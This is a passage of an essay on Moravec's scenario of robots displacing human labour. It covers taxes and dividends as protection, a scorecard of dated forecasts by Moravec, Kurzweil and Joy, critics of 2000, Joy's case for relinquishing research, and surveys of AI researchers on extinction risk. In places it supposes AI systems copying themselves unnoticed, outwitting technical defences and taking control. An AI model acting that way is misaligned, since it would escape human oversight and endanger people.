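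Robots might stay on Earth even though space is bigger, because a company would first use whatever is cheapest, and that might be a field beside an existing power line. In Moravec's scenario, companies leave partly to escape high taxes, so if governments kept those taxes low, robots would probably compete with people for land for longer. Moravec also saw that machines in space might one day threaten Earth, and suggested extending the laws against outlaw companies to include planetary defence.

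### Taxes and ownership as protection

Moravec expected that owners would still collect dividends, so robots would not leave everyone poor. He compared the result to feudal society, with robots in the place of serfs. A few people would own everything, and the rest would live by selling services to them and to one another. He thought that a majority with votes and free time would not accept this. In the early 1980s, James Albus, head of automation at the National Bureau of Standards, proposed one alternative, which was to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec's own alternative was to pay people pensions out of taxes.

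Moravec's remedy would cost about $33 trillion a year if it gave each of 8.2 billion people $4,000, which is close to 30 per cent of what the world now produces. After two doublings of output, the share would be about 7 per cent if the price of subsistence did not change, or about 36 per cent if that price had risen fivefold. The remedy is therefore affordable in a rich robot economy unless resource prices rise nearly as fast as output, but its cost depends on prices that robots would push up.

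Collecting the money could be harder than finding a source for it. Moravec himself expected companies to leave places that taxed them too heavily, and poorer countries to attract them with lower rates. Binder makes the same point about regulation, arguing that robots forbidden in one state will be put to work in another. A tax on land would avoid this problem, because companies cannot move land abroad. In Barnett's equation, land also becomes more valuable as machines multiply, so the tax would raise more money as the need for it grew.

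Alaska already has something like Albus's trust. Since 1982 its Permanent Fund, built up from oil revenue, has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident. Politicians decide the amount each year, and it was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A person who relied on such a dividend to survive would need a much firmer guarantee.

Moravec and Binder draw opposite lessons from countries that live on oil. Moravec admired Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for spreading their new wealth among their citizens within a single generation, through free health care and undemanding government jobs. He noted that foreign workers there did the work that robots would do in his scenario. Those workers mostly don't share in the benefits, so the example shows generosity only towards residents with recognised claims. Binder fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".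 Governments have had to listen to their people because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and rulers who got their revenue and military force from machines could ignore them.

Moravec relied on the vote, which he thought would be one of the few advantages humans kept. Voting gives people little power if those who control the machines can ignore the result. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put the revenue into a public fund that its parliament oversees. People would probably be more likely to keep a share of what robots produce if they secured it by law while employers still needed their work and governments still needed their taxes.

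## Forecasts and expert criticism since 1999

The time available to pass such laws depends on how soon capable robots arrive. Moravec, Kurzweil and Joy all gave dates, and as of December 2026 enough of those dates have passed to show where they judged well. Critics attacked the scenario from the start, and we can check some of their claims too.

### The dated forecasts

Moravec derived his dates from an estimate of the brain's computing power. In an update of *Rise of the Robots* from about 2008, he started with the retina, whose circuits detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image ten times a second. Each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as those circuits, so he estimated that matching it would take 75 trillion instructions per second,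 which he rounded to 100 trillion. A personal computer of 2008 could execute about 10 billion, and he expected the gap to close in 20 or 30 years.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times as many. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that difference alone delays the date by more than eleven years.

| Forecast | Due | In December 2026 |
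|---|---|---|
| Moravec: human-sized robots do simple chores, such as dusting and taking out the rubbish | 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a $1,000 computer matches the brain | 2019 | Missed by a factor of more than a thousand, on his figure for the brain |
| Moravec: personal computers reach 100 trillion instructions per second | 2028–2038 | Reached early by graphics cards |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due; language models have passed short versions |
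| Joy: computers are a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000 | 2030 | Roughly on course |
| Joy: an intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Moravec: a robot has human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Not yet due; reasoning is early, manual skill late |

Joy's hardware forecast has held up well. A desktop computer of 2000 did roughly a billion calculations per second, and a top gaming graphics card of 2025 does about 100 trillion. That 100,000-fold gain in 25 years is a doubling every year and a half, the pace his forecast required. It came from silicon chips that do thousands of calculations at once, rather than from the molecular electronics that had changed his mind. Not every kind of program benefits, but neural networks can make full use of the gain.

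In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. The bet's rules are much stricter and require two-hour interviews.

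Moravec got the order wrong. He expected abstract reasoning to come in the last of his four generations of robots, when engineers would add descendants of theorem provers and expert systems to robots that already understood their surroundings. But neural networks trained largely on text learned to write programs and prove theorems without having bodies. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, while robots still could not reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec had himself observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

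Moravec also thought that robots mainly lacked computing power. He said 20 billion instructions per second would be enough for a robot that people could program for almost any simple chore. Graphics cards now do about 5,000 times as much, so something else, possibly reliability, must have held robots back. Moravec reported that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, and that they wanted at least six months without trouble. A household robot that did 20 chores a day would have to complete about 3,650 in a row to meet that standard.

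None of the three gave a date by which robots would copy themselves without people. Moravec came closest, forecasting that by 2025 factory supercomputers would plan the assembly of a robot unaided. In 2025 engineers still did much of that planning. The record of missed and successful dates is therefore little help in judging forecasts of self-reproduction.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil graded his own predictions in a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (only a year or two late), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his grading, 86 per cent were correct or essentially correct.

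Independent graders were much less generous. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to judge the same set of forecasts. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they judged forecasts right about as often as wrong. In a second round, 34 volunteers judged 105 predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale, and most graded the whole list. About half of the 3,078 verdicts were "false", another 15 per cent were "weakly false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

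Kurzweil and his graders disagree partly because of vague wording, which a charitable reader can interpret as a success. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* complains that this makes the predictions hard to score. They also disagree because some predictions make several claims at once. If a prediction has three parts and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only about half the time. Someone who gives credit for a mostly correct prediction will therefore give a far higher score than someone who requires every part to be right.

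The volunteers were unanimous on five predictions, judging all of them false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, including one about an artificial sense of touch that convinces the whole body. Other predictions failed more because of what people wanted than because of what engineers could build. The predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019 but came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

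Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but too early. The human-level machine he predicted for 2029 would arrive in 2039 if he is consistently ten years early, or in 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Doubling his timescale looks like much too large a correction for machine reasoning, given the progress since 2019, though it might still fit robots.

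In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared Kurzweil's book with four other cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. Moravec's and Joy's forecasts fit these conclusions fairly well, since both were most accurate when they extrapolated a measured trend in computing power.

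### The critics of 2000

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the social theorist Paul Duguid answered Joy in the magazine The Industry Standard in April 2000. They argued that he had projected technology into the future but left out society's power to respond. In their view, technology and society shape each other, so a forecast that includes only one will be wrong. Their examples included genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable until protesters and governments slowed them.

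This criticism applies more to Joy than to Moravec, whose scenario already includes a social response in the form of taxes and pensions. It also assumes that people will notice the danger in time. European shoppers could refuse genetically modified food because they knew it was on sale and had alternatives, but the owner of a TV box may not notice that it runs part of a self-copying program.

In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued that faster chips would not by themselves produce a mind, because large programs were becoming slower and more fragile even as hardware improved exponentially. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as the robots were about to finish it off. Kurzweil replied that software had improved too. He gave the example of speech recognition, where a $5,000 program in 1985 could recognize 1,000 words and a $50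 program in 2000 could recognize 100,000.

Kurzweil has been closer to right in this argument, because programmers no longer write the most important part of AI systems by hand. A neural network acquires its abilities in training, and more computing power improves them. Lanier's worry about fragility still applies in another form, since nobody can find a trained network's rare failures by reading through it.

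Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, asked in a 2001 article in Nature why artificial creatures still fell so far short of living ones. He offered four possible explanations: a few wrong settings, surroundings that were too simple, too little computing power, or something missing from our understanding of biology. Computing power has since mattered a great deal for language and mathematics. Brooks's doubts have proved more accurate for robot bodies. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030.

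In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks argued that nobody would build a hostile superintelligent robot by accident, because people would meet many weaker versions first. This is a fair argument about robots, which take years to develop and deploy. It is weaker for software, because a model can gain abilities in one training run that its developers discover only when they test it.

The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel, who had written a master's thesis on machines that test and reproduce themselves, drew on that experience to object to Joy. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) pointed out that nobody had managed to build von Neumann's machine in half a century. He expected a machine that could live off raw materials to be very hard to design, but thought that anyone able to design one could easily make it immune to mutation. He also argued that people can predict new engineering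 fairly safely, but not new science. He considered intelligence a matter of science, so he put little trust in predicted dates for human-level machines.

He also argued that people who understood intelligence well enough to build it could use that understanding to make themselves more intelligent. If so, Moravec was wrong to present superior robots and unchanged humans as the only options. But engineers have since built very capable systems without understanding in detail how they work. They can improve a system by training a bigger network, but they learn little from this about how to improve a brain.

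George Gilder, at whose conference Joy had met Kurzweil, attacked Joy from the political right. In "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!", a 2001 article in The American Spectator, he and Richard Vigilante presented Joy's essay as useful to opponents of capitalism, who had lost socialism as a cause and could now demand control of technology in the name of survival. They were right that enforcing a ban on research would require sweeping powers. But a warning can be true no matter who benefits from it politically, and Kurzweil, who also opposed broad bans, still thought the dangers were real.

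### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy argued that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century mostly required rare materials, large installations and a government's money, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge. Small groups could therefore misuse these newer technologies, and self-replication could turn one mistake into a catastrophe. Because the danger would come from knowledge, he concluded that people have to limit the pursuit of some of it by giving up certain research.

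The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him because it rested on self-interest. Such weapons take great effort to invent but little to copy, so even a powerful country is safer if it never invents them. He cited the atomic bomb as a warning. Fear of Germany had started the project, yet nearly all the physicists continued after Germany surrendered because the work had gained momentum.

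Joy knew that relinquishment would be hard to verify. Inspectors would need access to private companies as well as governments, which would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to have the courage to report violations. He did not trust technical defences, because he thought a shield able to destroy self-replicating machines everywhere would be very dangerous and might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body.

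Kurzweil gave his fullest answer to Joy in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that broad relinquishment would deprive people of cures and wealth and would require a totalitarian government. It would also drive research underground, as he had told Joy in 2000. He thought that, with government investment, defences could keep pace with new threats, as they had with computer viruses.

Defences can still take too long to catch up. Scientists sequenced the virus behind COVID-19 within weeks of the first reports and had vaccines within a year, but well over a million people had died by then. Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical defence would work against machines more intelligent than people, because they could find ways around it. He hoped that such machines would share human values. His argument about defences therefore applies more to viruses and grey goo than to the robots of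 Moravec's scenario.

Joy's premise has also proved partly wrong for AI, which makes relinquishment easier than he supposed. The most capable models need huge data centres filled with chips that very few factories can make, and governments can find and count those. Published models, however, are as easy to copy as Joy feared.

Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil agreed more than their essays suggest. In October 2005 they jointly criticised the American government in The New York Times for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil accepted narrow relinquishment of this kind, and later proposals resemble it. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

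Support for going further has grown among researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Slowing down is much milder than what Joy proposed, and because the survey combines it with stopping, it doesn't show how many would go as far as he did.

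### What surveys ask about extinction

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 researchers. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Answers varied widely, with the middle 90 per cent ranging from 0 to 70 per cent.

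The wording of the questions may have influenced who answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took the existential threat for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

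The wording of a question also has a large effect on the dates researchers give. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they said 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year gap must come mostly from how people react to the two questions.

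UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the dominant answer. This is compatible with the 5 per cent median, since someone can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry more about something that seems almost certain, such as misinformation.

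Other studies count much smaller harms than extinction as catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For 18 of these, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more if present trends continue. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina caused.

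Some researchers inside the field now give far higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, and 70 per cent over three years is about 33 per cent a year. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Such researchers know the newest systems well, but many chose their work because they were already worried.

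These questions rarely treat robots or software that reproduce and evolve as a separate risk. An answer of 5 per cent may cover a pandemic designed with AI, a war between automated armies, or a single system that takes control without copying itself. Kauk asked about causes, but surveyed 241 language models instead of people. "Evolutionary pressures among AIs" was one of several examples of an AI race, a category that received 10 per cent of the answers, against 88 per cent for loss of control. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys. No survey of this kind can settle the 2026 dispute over evolvable AI, because none measures how much of the danger researchers attribute to selection.

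### The direction of recent errors

Recent forecasts of progress in AI software have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

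Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He had also expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but by September of that year it had reached 94 per cent.

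Todd blames part of this on adding where he should have multiplied. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, adding two percentage points each year gives a forecast of 10 per cent after three more years, whereas continued doubling gives 32 per cent.

The most aggressive forecasts erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. At the revised rate, a development the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that a group of forecasters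 in 2025 was about right on benchmarks, but underestimated companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. New abilities take time to change an economy, and the price rises Moravec predicted would come only after that change. Experts therefore do not always underestimate AI, and they have badly overestimated progress in robots. Moravec recalls that experts in the 1950s expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two, and his own date of 2010 for general household robots was also too early. If AI systems take over much of the research in robotics, robot bodies may start to improve as quickly as software has, but the need for factories, mines and months of testing would still impose limits that do not apply to mathematical proofs.
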